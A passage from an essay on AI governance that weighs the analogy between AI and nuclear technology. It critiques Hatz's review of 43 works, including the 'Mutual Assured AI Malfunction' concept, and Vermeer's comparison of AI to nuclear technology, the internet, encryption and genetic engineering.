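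The charge about cartels was also overstated in June 2025, when a few companies still made nearly all advanced chips, but the case for it has since become stronger. If developers can train leading models with less computation than the legal threshold, a country needs fewer of the restricted chips to compete.

Hatz accepts most of the differences the critics list, but finds that the 43 works in her review use nuclear history for purposes that don't depend on close likeness. Some borrow its concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals refrain from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Other works use the history as a warning and draw lessons from the ways AI differs. If the IAEA's methods fail for software, for example, a treaty's designers have reason to look at hardware.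 Others cite the plans of 1946 to show that serious people once considered giving up a great deal of sovereignty, which makes similar proposals for AI easier to discuss.

This is a good argument for studying the comparison but gives only limited support for acting on it, because knowing that a model won't transfer does not tell anyone what to build instead. Hatz's choice of works also biases the result. She included only those that explicitly draw on the nuclear case to learn about AI, and left out any that did not engage with it closely or made no recommendations. Most people who thought the comparison useless would not have written such a work. Hatz also notes that AI changes so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history may shift before researchers finish studying it.

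Vermeer's approach answers the critics better because it distinguishes between kinds of AI. He looks at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asks which kinds of AI resemble each. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Low-risk AI could have looser, mostly private governance, like the internet's. AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain is closer to genetic engineering.

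Frontier AI fitted the nuclear description fairly well when Vermeer wrote in 2024. Cheaper training and open weights are making some of it more like genetic engineering, where the record is mixed. In the 1970s scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, agreed on safety rules and then resumed. The pause held because a small community of researchers agreed on the risks. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited babies, although other researchers knew about the work and Chinese regulations forbade it. Vermeer finds no comparable agreement about risk among people who work on AI.
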